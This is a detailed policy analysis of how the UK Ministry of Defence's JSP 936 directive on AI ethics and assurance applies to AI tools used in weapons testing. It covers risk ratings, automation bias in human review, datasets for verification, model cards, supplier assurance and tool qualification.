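Suppose a language model condenses 200 trial reports a year into two-page summaries for a panel that advises on whether troops may use a weapon. It omits an important limitation from one report in a hundred, or two a year. An engineer who compares each summary with the full report catches four omissions in five, so a faulty summary reaches the panel about once every two and a half years.

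Troops could be hurt if the panel then cleared a weapon for conditions that nobody had tested. A summary could also harm soldiers who took part in the trials by spreading their medical details. The team could have software copy each report's limitations word for word, remove personal details before the model receives the text, and give the panel the full report as well as the summary. It would also have to organise the engineer's check itself because, as Thomas reported, the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information.

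With these controls, the illustrative rating is moderate, and approval stays within the organisation. If the panel read only the summaries in practice, the full report would no longer work as a control, and a rating of major would be fairer. A model that only helped staff find old reports in an archive would probably be rated minor.

### Does a test tool count as "AI in kinetic effects"?

The directive gives special attention to "AI in kinetic effects" and to novel and contentious applications (paragraph 89). In military usage, kinetic effects are the results of physical force, such as an explosion or an impact, though the directive does not define the term.

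On a narrow reading, the phrase excludes test tools because they apply no force. The directive's passage on governance supports this reading, since its example of AI that needs extra governance is "systems that achieve kinetic effect" (paragraph 96), and a surrogate on a server has no kinetic effect. A wider reading would also be hard to limit, because even software that schedules ammunition deliveries has some influence on which munitions are used and where.

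One argument for reading "AI in kinetic effects" more widely is that the extra governance exists because of public concern about the responsible use of AI in defence. A surrogate that helps put a faulty missile into service contributes to the damage that missile later does, even though several people make decisions in between. The phrase is also looser than "systems that achieve kinetic effect", and the ministry asks teams to consider AI over its whole life and as part of a wider system.

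The narrow reading fits the text better. The safety surrogate might still receive special attention as a novel and contentious application, because few people would consider it routine to replace safety firings with predictions. If engineers later built the same surrogate into the launcher to signal to the soldier when to fire, it would become part of the weapon, and both readings would cover it.

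The practical difference may be small. Teams must refer special-attention applications, and any other AI project, to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership" (paragraph 90). That condition most naturally applies to both groups, so a detector with a minor rating would not need referral even if it counted as kinetic. The Dstl-backed card omits the condition and describes special-attention applications as going to the unit for further review. The directive takes precedence over a training card, but a team in doubt should consult the unit.

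### The objection about paperwork

Engineers could object that they already do all this. The safety case for the launch motor identifies who could be injured and how, and the ministry has a separate policy for models. An ethical assessment of the same surrogate might repeat the same hazards in different words. The Army made a milder version of this point in its contribution to the 2025 report, accepting that AI needs careful planning but adding that "governance should not be overly bureaucratic".

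The ministry calls for a proportionate approach and tells organisations to adapt their existing processes rather than duplicate them. Teams can add the ethical assessment to their traditional risk management (paragraph 92), and a safety or quality manager with enough competence and independence can also act as the project's ethics manager (paragraph 106). For the telemetry detector, a page of answers attached to the trial's risk register might be enough.

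This answer is convincing for the detector. It helps less with the surrogate, which has to go to a senior committee and wait for a decision. But the surrogate's assessment also covers questions that a safety case can easily leave out, such as whether to use AI at all and what would happen without it. It takes the decision away from the programme, which saves money each time a firing is cancelled.

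The 2025 report identifies finding enough suitably qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge across all the RAISO statements. An expert who spends a week on a minor tool has less time for a major one, so quickly separating minor tools from major ones at the start matters more than completing a thorough form for every tool.

### The American toolkit

The US Department of Defense has a similar but optional set of questions. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 and describes it as a "voluntary process" that users can tailor. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, an assessment called SHIELD and a set of "statements of concern" help a team plan its controls, and both draw on a guide to sources of risk. That guide, CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, is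 also voluntary and includes an approach to quantifying risk.

The toolkit is public, so a British test team could borrow from it while Part 2 remains internal. Slides by the department's chief of responsible AI, Johnson (2025), describe a short version with only the most essential questions, and a filter that selects questions by the user's role. They also list links to other requirements, including MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard for system safety. These links could reduce the duplication that engineers object to. According to CDAO, a separate toolkit for generative AI has a guide that helps users decide whether the technology suits their need. That guide would be a good starting point for the team with the report summariser.

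American practice is uneven. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four respondents also said that no requirements for their case matched the department's responsible-AI tenets. GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office behind the toolkit had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

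The meaning of responsible AI has also changed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the January 2026 strategy, it includes using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. CDAO describes the toolkit in one place as a way to address "potential risks and ethical considerations", but a nearly identical description elsewhere mentions only potential risks. The difference may be only editorial, and either wording would cover a surrogate's risk to a soldier. Britain has no comparable public audit of its assessments, since the 2025 report is the ministry's own summary of what its organisations told it.

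## What human involvement requires of a test team

Several of the illustrative risk ratings depended on an engineer checking the tool's output. This check reduces risk only to the extent that the engineer can realistically notice an error and act on it. UK policy addresses this through context-appropriate human involvement, which means giving people roles that suit a system's use and risk and that let them keep control of it.

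### From weapons to evidence

The phrase entered British policy in connection with weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) called for such involvement in "weapons which identify, select and attack targets". A member of the House of Lords soon asked how the ministry would explain the idea in more detail to the officers who had to apply it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, replied that officials and military staff were still exploring how to deliver the policy.

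In the 2024 cover note to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence bases its AI policy on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through involvement appropriate to the context. One footnote requires control over the "operation and effects" of autonomous systems, and a surrogate model running on a server is not one. But paragraph 117 extends the concern with human factors to all applications, from combat systems to administrative and support systems, and the duties that follow from it are not limited to weapons. None of these duties mentions test tools, so they apply to a test tool only as general requirements.

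A test tool takes effect through the conclusions people draw from it, so controlling it means being able to stop a wrong prediction from becoming a finding. This is easier than controlling a weapon in one respect. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish) lists reasons why people may be unable to supervise a military system as it runs, such as that an enemy may jam the link or that the system may have to react faster than a person can. Neither applies much to a test report, which can usually wait. But a wrong hit rate is harder to notice than a missile flying the wrong way, because it looks just like a correct one. The ministry makes a similar point about digital systems in general, whose incorrect behaviour may be more subtle because their output is not physical (paragraph 37).

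Boardman and McNeish are researchers at Dstl, and their paper draws on four years of work by a NATO research group. It does not represent ministry policy. It describes six aspects of human control, each a matter of degree, and all six can be applied to the missile's surrogate. A risk owner has freedom of choice if the programme can still fire more missiles in the cold, and very little if it has already given up the range booking. The team can change the tool's behaviour if it can, for example, block predictions below the coldest temperature at which a missile was fired. People also need time to examine a result before the report is due. They need to understand the situation, including what happened at the range that day, and the tool, including which firings engineers fitted it to. Finally, they need to predict where the tool will go wrong, which an engineer who knows about the weak battery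 and the mild-weather training data can do.

If most of these are missing, control is only "nominal", meaning that someone is in the process mainly to satisfy a policy and has little power to change the outcome. Boardman and McNeish connect this with the "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could not really control. An engineer who signs off on 400 telemetry recordings after spending an afternoon on the ten the detector ranked highest is in that position. *Human in the loop*, from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), calls putting a person in the loop a sticking plaster for AI security in defence.

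People therefore have to exercise much of their control over a test tool before anyone reads its output. Boardman and McNeish spread human involvement over the whole life of a system, from requirements and training data through testing and rehearsal to a debrief after use. For a surrogate, choosing which firings to train it on may matter more than any later review. They also reproduce draft requirements from the NATO group that leave blanks for each project to fill, such as "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and decide. A test team could fill that blank with fifteen minutes per recording, then check whether its reviewers get that long.

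### The duties in JSP 936

Under the ministry's directive, responsibility does not rest on the operator alone (paragraph 56). The governance chain, meaning the managers and boards above a project, must identify who is responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of training data, and those people must agree to it (paragraph 57). For every agreed context of use, somebody must also set out where human involvement takes place and who is ultimately accountable (paragraph 58). If the context changes, the team must review both. For example, a planner who was accountable for a surrogate's output may not know that an analyst has since used it as a test result.

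Function allocation is the division of tasks between people and machines. Under paragraph 125, a team must analyse it for every mode in which the tool works, and must ensure that people remain in control of the effects and accountable for them. One way to think about the division comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme. *Application of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning to Operations Research* (McKenzie, Abel and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a task to AI with delegating it to a human analyst, who has some autonomy but must involve others in decisions with large consequences.

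If the engineer reads only the top 50 of the 400 recordings ranked by the telemetry detector, nobody has judged the other 350, although the report will probably imply that somebody did. The analysis should name the person who decided that those recordings could go unread. The test team should also leave the interpretation of odd traces to people.

Besides teaching people to operate the tool, training should help them calibrate their trust, which means relying on the tool about as much as its performance deserves in the conditions at hand (paragraphs 129 and 130). The ministry calls it essential to include edge cases that put the team under strain and force it back to older ways of working. For the detector, this could mean a day with planted faults, including some it is known to miss, and an hour with the detector switched off. Staff must have training and supervision until they are competent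 (paragraph 185), and the organisation must bring in outside support if it lacks the skill (paragraph 186). Users must also take part in testing the tool, including after it is retrained (paragraph 122).

For important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should make additional checks on the AI's output (paragraph 180). A decision to accept a missile surely qualifies. This is only a recommendation, but a team that didn't follow it would have trouble explaining why. Where a tool in effect gives advice, the team should also identify alternative sources of information (paragraph 42) so that it can judge how much influence the tool has. For example, an analyst who has the results of twelve firings, and not only the tool's prediction, can compare the two.

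The directive does not divide these duties among the members of a test team. The table gives one workable division for the cold-weather surrogate.

| Task | Person | What the person does | Nearest basis in JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the question | Test lead, with the risk owner | States the decision and the result it needs: at least 90 per cent hits at −30 °C | Paragraph 58 (must) |
| Limits the tool | Test lead, on the model engineer's advice | Rules out predictions below the coldest firing | Paragraph 125 (must) |
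| Checks the output | Weapons analyst who did not build the surrogate | Estimates the hit rate from the raw firings, then compares | Paragraph 180 (should) |
| Overrides it | The same analyst, with the test lead | Rejects a prediction; the test lead then asks for live shots or reports a gap | Paragraph 125 (must) |
| Signs | Test lead for the report, risk owner for the risk | Signs with any unresolved disagreement attached | Paragraphs 56 to 58 (58 is a must) |

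In a small trials unit, one person could take the roles in two of these rows, but the model engineer should not also check the output. A panel made up entirely of data scientists might never ask about the battery. According to Whittaker, the handbook that builds on JSP 936 sorts the people involved into business, technical and user groups and stresses that all three should be represented, so that testing covers both operational and technical viewpoints.

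Like much public guidance, these paragraphs set no numbers, such as how many errors a reviewer has to catch. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance, found that they call for testing and oversight without specifying measures or thresholds. American policy has a similar weakness. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* rates human oversight of its hypothetical targeting programme as only partly covered in the Pentagon's rules for buying software, because a programme can start development before anyone has verified that meaningful oversight is technically possible. A test team that relied on those rules alone would have the same problem.

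### How people check automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject correct automated advice. No controlled experiment on weapons testers appears to be public, so the evidence has to come from studies of other people who check machines.

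The closest military evidence is from West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. Each cadet made an initial identification, then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The cadets were compared with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier trials, where the picture contained enough information to identify the aircraft, the public switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials where the AI's advice was right, so the rate when its advice was wrong would be higher.

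Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for test teams because it suggests that trained people use information about how well a tool has been tested. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they did not test the cause. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task itself and so had less reason to defer. In the practice round, before any advice, they got 77 per cent right, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

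*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examines a task more like reading test data. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. They did half of each set under a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and more experienced experts relied on it less.

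Older work found larger effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A rough model is that readers copy the AI some fraction of the time and otherwise work unaided. If the higher figures are for cases with correct suggestions, that fraction equals the drop in correct ratings, about 60 per cent for the inexperienced readers and 37 per cent for the very experienced ones.

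*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. All four that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Three of the nine also used such experts, and they found much weaker effects. So a missile engineer reading missile data may do considerably better than a paid online worker. But the mammography result is a reason not to rely on this, because the readers in that study were radiologists doing a radiologist's task.

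Kahn and colleagues tested only errors of commission, in which the AI gives a wrong output and a person can disagree with it. A fault detector's most dangerous error is missing a fault and raising no alert. People probably find a missing alert harder to question than a wrong label, since nothing prompts them to look, but these experiments do not measure how much harder.

### When two checks are not independent

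Suppose several seasons of test data contain 1,000 faults. A detector misses 5 per cent of them, or 50. A reviewer who works independently misses 10 per cent of faults, and so misses 5 of those 50. Only 0.5 per cent of the faults get past both, which looks excellent in a safety case.

Now suppose that the reviewer sees the detector's output first. When the detector has missed a fault, the reviewer accepts the all-clear 60 per cent of the time and otherwise performs as before. Of the 50 missed faults, the reviewer therefore accepts 30 as clear, examines the other 20 properly and misses 2 of those. In total, 32 faults get through, or 3.2 per cent, more than six times the figure in the safety case.

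With t for the tool's miss rate, r for the reviewer's own miss rate and a for the share of the tool's misses that the reviewer simply accepts, the combined miss rate is

t × [a + (1 − a) × r].

The 60 per cent is an assumption, and on the rough model above it matches the figure for inexperienced radiologists. At 37 per cent, the figure for very experienced radiologists, about 2.2 per cent of faults would get through.

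The pair still misses fewer faults than the detector alone (5 per cent) or the reviewer alone (10 per cent), so this is not a reason to avoid the detector. Effort is better spent on reducing deference than on finding a more accurate reviewer. A reviewer who misses half as many faults but defers just as often lowers the combined miss rate only from 3.2 to 3.1 per cent, while halving the deference lowers it to about 1.9 per cent.

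A more accurate tool can let more faults through if reviewers trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If a better detector missed 4 per cent of faults instead of 5, but reviewers trusted it more and accepted 80 per cent of its misses instead of 60, 3.2 per cent of all faults would get through, up from 3 per cent.

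The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer never dismisses a correct warning. Suppose the reviewer wrongly dismisses 2 per cent of the 950 faults that the detector flagged. That adds 19 missed faults to the 32, for a total of 51, which is one more than the organisation would have missed without a reviewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a fatal case of algorithm aversion, in which the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft. A test team could reasonably let one person raise a fault but require two to dismiss a warning.

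Two checks can also fail together without deference, because a person may miss the same faint faults that the detector misses. If the reviewer misses 40 per cent of those faults, not 10, then 2 per cent of all faults get through. A second AI would not necessarily help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes once researchers counted their shared errors. To measure the reviewer's miss rate on such faults, a team has to plant faults that the detector is known to miss and count how many the reviewer finds.

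### What makes a check real

According to the formula, a real check requires a reviewer who accepts the tool's answer less often, is good at finding errors unaided, and can make a rejection affect the outcome.

**Making a judgement before seeing the tool's answer** is the most direct way to reduce deference. The analyst in the table estimates the hit rate from the firings before opening the surrogate's prediction, and the engineer reads a recording before seeing its score. This may not be enough, because the cadets also answered first and some still switched to wrong advice. The first judgement should therefore stay on record, and any disagreement with the tool should go to a third person so that the reviewer cannot quietly revise that judgement. If every disagreement is investigated properly, the combined miss rate returns towards 0.5 per cent.

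**Access to raw data** determines whether a reviewer can find defects. A person who sees only a two-page summary cannot know that the full report had a limitation on page 31. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of access with AI models reviewing AI drafts of financial statements. When the reviewer could look up zero, one, three or nine lines of the source, where nine covered everything, it caught 0, 32, 48 and 100 per cent of the defective drafts. When it could choose, it nearly always made nine look-ups or none, and it stopped checking when told that defects were rare, somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent. Human reviewers may change their behaviour less abruptly, but telling them that a tool is almost never wrong gives them a reason not to check.

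**Time** for human review is easy to calculate. Reviewing 400 recordings at fifteen minutes each takes 100 hours. An engineer with one 40-hour week has only six minutes for each, and Rosbach and colleagues found that experts under time pressure gave the AI's estimate more weight. If the schedule allows only a week, the plan should assign two or three engineers or state that some recordings will go unread.

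**Competence** means being able to do the task without the tool, which a job title does not prove. The 10 per cent miss rate in the example may well be too low. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an older trial of scientific peer review in which 203 reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors. A reviewer that weak would let 3.3 per cent of the faults past even with no deference to the tool. In another trial it describes, short training packages improved reviewers only modestly. Test teams should therefore measure their reviewers on planted faults rather than assume that training has worked. Engineers should also practise without the tool, because those who only confirm a detector's findings may lose the ability to find faults themselves.

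A reviewer's doubts can change the result only if the reviewer has the **authority to reject** a prediction. If a programme manager can restore a rejected prediction without giving a reason, the reviewer's miss rate hardly matters. Even small obstacles can discourage rejection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a prediction takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a meeting, the software's design encourages acceptance. Requiring a short written reason for both would remove most of that difference. For the most serious decisions, someone outside the programme may need to hold the power to refuse.

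These checks cost money, and running them blind on everything could use up what the tool saved. In *Counting the Bandages*, having a cheap model draft and a stronger one check cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model do the work alone, and took about three times as long. A test team can keep the full check for results that replace firings or support a safety claim, and use a much lighter one for a detector that only sets the reading order. If the team cannot afford a real check and can tolerate missing 5 per cent of faults, it can still use the detector, but it should report the 5 per cent miss rate and not count the reviewer's signature as a second safeguard.

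## Evidence that the tool itself is dependable

The calculations about reviewers assumed that a detector misses 5 per cent of faults. In a real trials unit, someone has to measure that figure and a risk owner has to decide whether to believe it. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) describes dependability as how much a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context, but provides no scale for it. Confidence in the system must match how much people rely on it, and risk owners must judge throughout the AI's life whether the evidence is adequate (paragraph 6). The MOD wrote these rules for AI in general, so applying them to test tools takes some interpretation.

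### Requirements and hazards

Engineers can normally trace a software requirement to the code that fulfils it. With machine learning, they can often trace it only partway (paragraph 139), because the model's behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. The team must therefore show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement (paragraph 144). The requirement must also state the conditions in which the tool has to work and how the training and test data are distributed (paragraph 145).

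The cold-weather surrogate needs a more specific requirement than "predict the missile's hit rate," such as "predict the hit rate to within three percentage points from −30 °C to +40 °C, using firings spread across that range." A team that wrote the more specific requirement would see at once that it had hardly any cold firings.

The team must also analyse the hazards the AI introduces (paragraph 141) and pass new ones to the safety process for the wider system (paragraph 142). For a test tool, the main hazard is a false statement in the evidence. Suppose a detector learns from recordings in which one pressure sensor always read 5 per cent low. It will treat the low readings as normal and may flag a correctly calibrated replacement as faulty. The ministry recommends including such data failures in the analysis. The engineers who maintain the missile's safety case may be relying on the same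 sensor, so they need to know about these failures.

### Training, test and verification data

Teams must produce three separate datasets (paragraphs 156 and 158). One team of engineers fits the model to the training data and uses the test data to decide when the model is good enough. A separate team uses the verification data to check the finished model. "Test data" here means data for testing the model, although in a trials unit all three datasets may come from weapons tests.

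The third set is necessary because the second becomes less reliable as developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions. Suppose they try 20 versions of a detector on a test set containing 50 faults, and each version has a true miss rate of 10 per cent, so a typical version misses five. If the results vary independently, there is about an even chance that at least one version will miss no more than one fault, and the developers will choose it. They will then believe that it misses at most 2 per cent of faults, although it will miss about 10 per cent on fresh data.

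If the data are divided at random, the three sets may not be separate. One firing may produce dozens of recordings from different sensors, so a random division puts recordings from nearly every firing in all three sets, and the model can score well by recognising firings it was trained on. It is safer to keep all the recordings from a firing in the same set, and safer still to do this for each production batch of missiles.

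If a team divides a single dataset, the ministry recommends checking that the parts have the same characteristics as the whole (paragraph 159). This is sensible, but the parts will also share any gaps in the whole. If the dataset has no firings below −10 °C, the verification part won't either, and a surrogate that is badly wrong at −30 °C will pass. The ministry also recommends collecting verification data separately where possible and including cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the operating context (paragraph 160). This gives better protection, but separate collection uses firings that the tool was meant to save.

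The data should also be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate (paragraph 157). Balanced data is hard to get for a fault detector because real faults are rare, so engineers may have to plant artificial ones. The ministry advises care with synthetic data because an AI can respond to features that a person would not notice (paragraph 163). For example, a planted fault might leave a tiny jump where an engineer pasted it into the recording, and the detector could learn to find the jump instead of the fault.

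### Verification inside and outside the operating context

Verification must cover the whole operating context, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases (paragraph 170). An average score is weak evidence of this. A detector that correctly classifies all of 190 mild-weather recordings but only five of ten cold-weather ones scores 97.5 per cent overall, although it does no better than chance in the cold.

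The ministry therefore recommends evidence that the verification was sufficient, such as measures of how much of the operating context it covered (paragraph 173). For example, four temperature bands, three ages of rocket motor and two types of launcher give 24 combinations. A risk owner would learn more from knowing that the tool was verified in 15 of them than from an extra decimal place in its accuracy figure.

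The team must also demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the operating context (paragraph 171). For a test tool, this usually means giving no answer. If −40 °C is outside a surrogate's range, it should return no prediction for that temperature. If a language model receives a scanned report with unreadable pages, it should list those pages rather than summarise the rest without mentioning them. Many models produce an answer for any input, so engineers often have to add a separate check that withholds the answer. A temperature limit is easy to program, but it won't detect a change of battery that nobody has reported to the test team.

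### Model cards and system cards

Every model for real-world use must come with the information people need to understand the risk of using it, including its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses (paragraph 165). The Defence AI Centre's 2026 *AI Practitioner's Handbook* has templates for recording this information. Whittaker describes model cards as short documents that set out a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Teams update them as the model changes, which leaves an auditable record and makes reuse easier.

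This card is for an invented detector that flags suspect telemetry recordings. It uses those headings and the contents of paragraph 165, but isn't the official template.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flags recordings that an engineer should examine first |
| Unsuitable use | Clearing a recording so that nobody reads it |
| Operating context | Current missile design, −10 °C to +40 °C, 1,000 readings a second |
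| Training data | 900 recordings from 300 successful firings at one range |
| Verification | Flagged 57 of 60 planted faults in recordings from a second range |
| Known weakness | All three missed faults were slow drifts in fin position |
| Dependency | Range staff must first mark any gaps in the radio signal |
| Outside its context | Returns "not assessed" |
| Repeat verification | After retraining, or after a change to the missile or its transmitter |

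The detector missed three of the 60 planted faults, or 5 per cent, which is the figure assumed earlier. Because the sample is small, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 12 per cent. The detector might therefore miss 120 faults in a thousand rather than 50. It would have to find at least 59 planted faults without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that its miss rate is no more than 5 per cent. If the card gave only the percentage, the risk owner could not see how uncertain it is.

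A model card also doesn't show how people use the detector. According to Whittaker, the handbook adds data cards and system cards, and a system card is meant to be the "single source of truth" on the whole system's risks and environment. For this detector, the system card should record whether the engineer reads each recording before or after seeing the flag, because that order can change how many faults both the engineer and the detector miss.

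The handbook presents assurance as a cycle, with resources that run from the start of a project through testing and deployment to monitoring. It maps the recommended activities, the evidence they require and the routes for escalating problems from the development team up to the RAISO. A team would recheck the card after each season of trials to see whether its entries were still true. The templates are guidance, but the directive requires much of what goes into them.

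### Monitoring and change control

A tool can start giving wrong results even if its code does not change. Once it is in use, the team must monitor its performance (paragraph 180) and the surrounding conditions, to confirm that it is still within its operating context (paragraph 179). For a test tool, those conditions include the range's cameras and sensors and the weapon itself. If the manufacturer changes the fin actuator, a detector trained on the old one may flag every healthy missile, or be of no use in detecting the new part's faults.

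When engineers update the model, they must test both the new behaviour and the old (paragraph 172). Suppose version 1 of the detector finds 54 of 60 planted faults and version 2 finds 57. Version 2 may have found all six faults that version 1 missed but missed three that version 1 caught. If those three are sticking fins, the update has removed the protection that the safety engineers cared about most. The team can see this only by comparing the versions fault by fault.

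Verification data also becomes less useful with repeated checks. If developers learn which faults version 2 missed and adjust version 3 to catch them, the 60 faults have effectively become test data. A careful team would keep some faults back or plant new ones for each major version.

Data that influence the output must be under configuration control as strict as the control over the AI itself (paragraph 162), so that staff can say exactly which version was trained on which recordings. The results must be tracked just as strictly. MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a discussion with outside experts about how organisations could track the many smaller actions that different AI systems had informed, and how people had checked them. Thomas reported that the ministry does not yet do this centrally, even for policy documents. A language model hosted by a supplier is harder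 to control than a detector on the trials unit's own server, because the supplier may replace it. The team should fix the version by contract, or run the same set of trial reports through the model before each period of use and compare the summaries.

### Evidence from suppliers

AI from an outside supplier must meet the same standard of confidence as AI that the ministry develops itself, and the team may have to do extra assurance work where the supplier's evidence falls short (paragraph 198). Suppliers must demonstrate their competence (paragraph 200). If they build on other companies' software, they must also argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the result (paragraph 201).

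The hardest requirement to meet is that the provenance of all data used to train and test the AI must be assured and documented (paragraph 202). A company that fits a surrogate model to data from ministry firings can do this, but one that sells an assistant built on a large commercial language model probably cannot, because it did not train the model and may not know what data went into it. The team would then have to tailor the requirement and manage the extra risk, for example by restricting the assistant to writing summaries that a person checks against the full report.

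Some of this has to go into the contract. The ministry recommends considering in contracts who owns the data, algorithms and models, and who has access to them throughout the tool's life (paragraph 203). CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* gives the reasons: AI can drift after delivery, depends on rights to the data and models behind it, and takes specialist judgement to assess. In the American toolkit, CDAO asks whether the buyer has arranged access to audit the model, agreed who is accountable if the system goes wrong, and budgeted for retraining and for keeping the cards up to date.

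The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) proposes a similar approach. Supplier and customer would both contribute to a system card, which would support an assurance case, the central document on whether a system is suitable for use. Contract clauses would compel suppliers to disclose more. Powell and Oswald also quote a warning that the process can become "a rubber-stamping exercise" if the buyer's scrutiny is weak. A test team that could not have built the detector may struggle to question the people who did, and outside help is scarce. According to a summary by the trade body techUK, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited supply of AI assurance to factors including skills gaps, unclear regulatory guidance and a lack of long-term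 funding.

### Defence Standard 00-055 and tool qualification

MOD's primary standard for software is *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), known by its number, Defence Standard 00-055. It covers how to achieve and assure the design integrity of programmable elements, which are the software and programmable hardware in a product, system or service. It addresses machine learning but not other kinds of AI, so teams may need to add their own measures for those (paragraph 23). Its companion, Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), is relevant because AI has effects only as part of a larger system. Both standards are about safety, so they may have little bearing on a surrogate for hit rates but are more relevant to one that replaces safety firings.

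Civil aviation decides more directly how much evidence a tool needs. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, and its companion DO-330, engineers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The rigour of qualification depends on how critical the software is and what an error in the tool could do. It has five levels, with level 1 the most demanding.

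| What the tool's error could do | Level for the most critical software | Nearest use of a test tool |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | None, if the missile is the product |
| Hide a fault, when the tool's result also justifies dropping other checks | 4 | A surrogate that replaces firings |
| Hide a fault, with other checks still in place | 5 | A detector used alongside full human reading |

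If the product is the missile, as the table assumes, no test tool can reach level 1 of the aviation scheme, because its output does not go into the missile. But a trials unit's product is evidence, and when an analyst copies a surrogate's prediction into a results table, any error in the prediction enters that product directly. So does any error in a language model's summary that nobody compares with the original. A team that borrows the scheme should treat the test report as the product, because otherwise the surrogate that hides the weak battery would get fairly light scrutiny.

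Aviation's top level would be hard for a machine-learning tool to reach, because it requires detailed evidence of how developers built the tool, including the kind of traceability that machine learning tends to lose. The lowest level mostly requires developers to show that the tool does what its users need, which is possible for a learned model.

JSP 936 does not adopt this scheme of sorting tools by whether an error could enter a product or hide a fault. The closest it comes is recommending civil standards where possible, after assessing whether they apply (paragraph 26). Even a programme that chose DO-178C for the missile's software would have to qualify only the tools that help build and check that software, not a surrogate that predicts hit rates. The ministry does relate confidence to reliance, and it recommends that planners define their tools and how they will generate confidence in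 them (paragraph 135). Developers must also justify the software libraries they use and check the libraries' output (paragraph 155). American accreditation depends on a model's stated use, which is closer to the aviation idea but still doesn't sort errors by where they end up.

### Starting from a claim

A team could comply with each of these duties and still have no clear argument that the tool is good enough for its job. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts from that argument. The framework is a proposal to the US department, not a rule, written by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit MITRE and a Johns Hopkins laboratory. It requires every system to support one top-level claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

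The work has three phases. In the first, developers describe the need and the system, break the main claim into smaller ones, and record in an assurance plan what evidence each requires and who will review it. In the second, they test the system, fix the problems they find and test again until the relevant people accept the case. In the third, they monitor the fielded system and reassess it at intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear; the claim lapses if they stop.

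For the telemetry detector, one smaller claim might be that it misses no more than 5 per cent of faults in current missiles. The card's result of 57 out of 60 would not support that claim with much confidence, and a reviewer would see this sooner than if the same result were filed in a folder of completed forms. The reviewer could also ask what would make the claim false, such as planted faults being easier to find than real ones. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call such objections "argument defeaters" and provide templates for them in a report for Dstl on autonomous systems that use machine learning.

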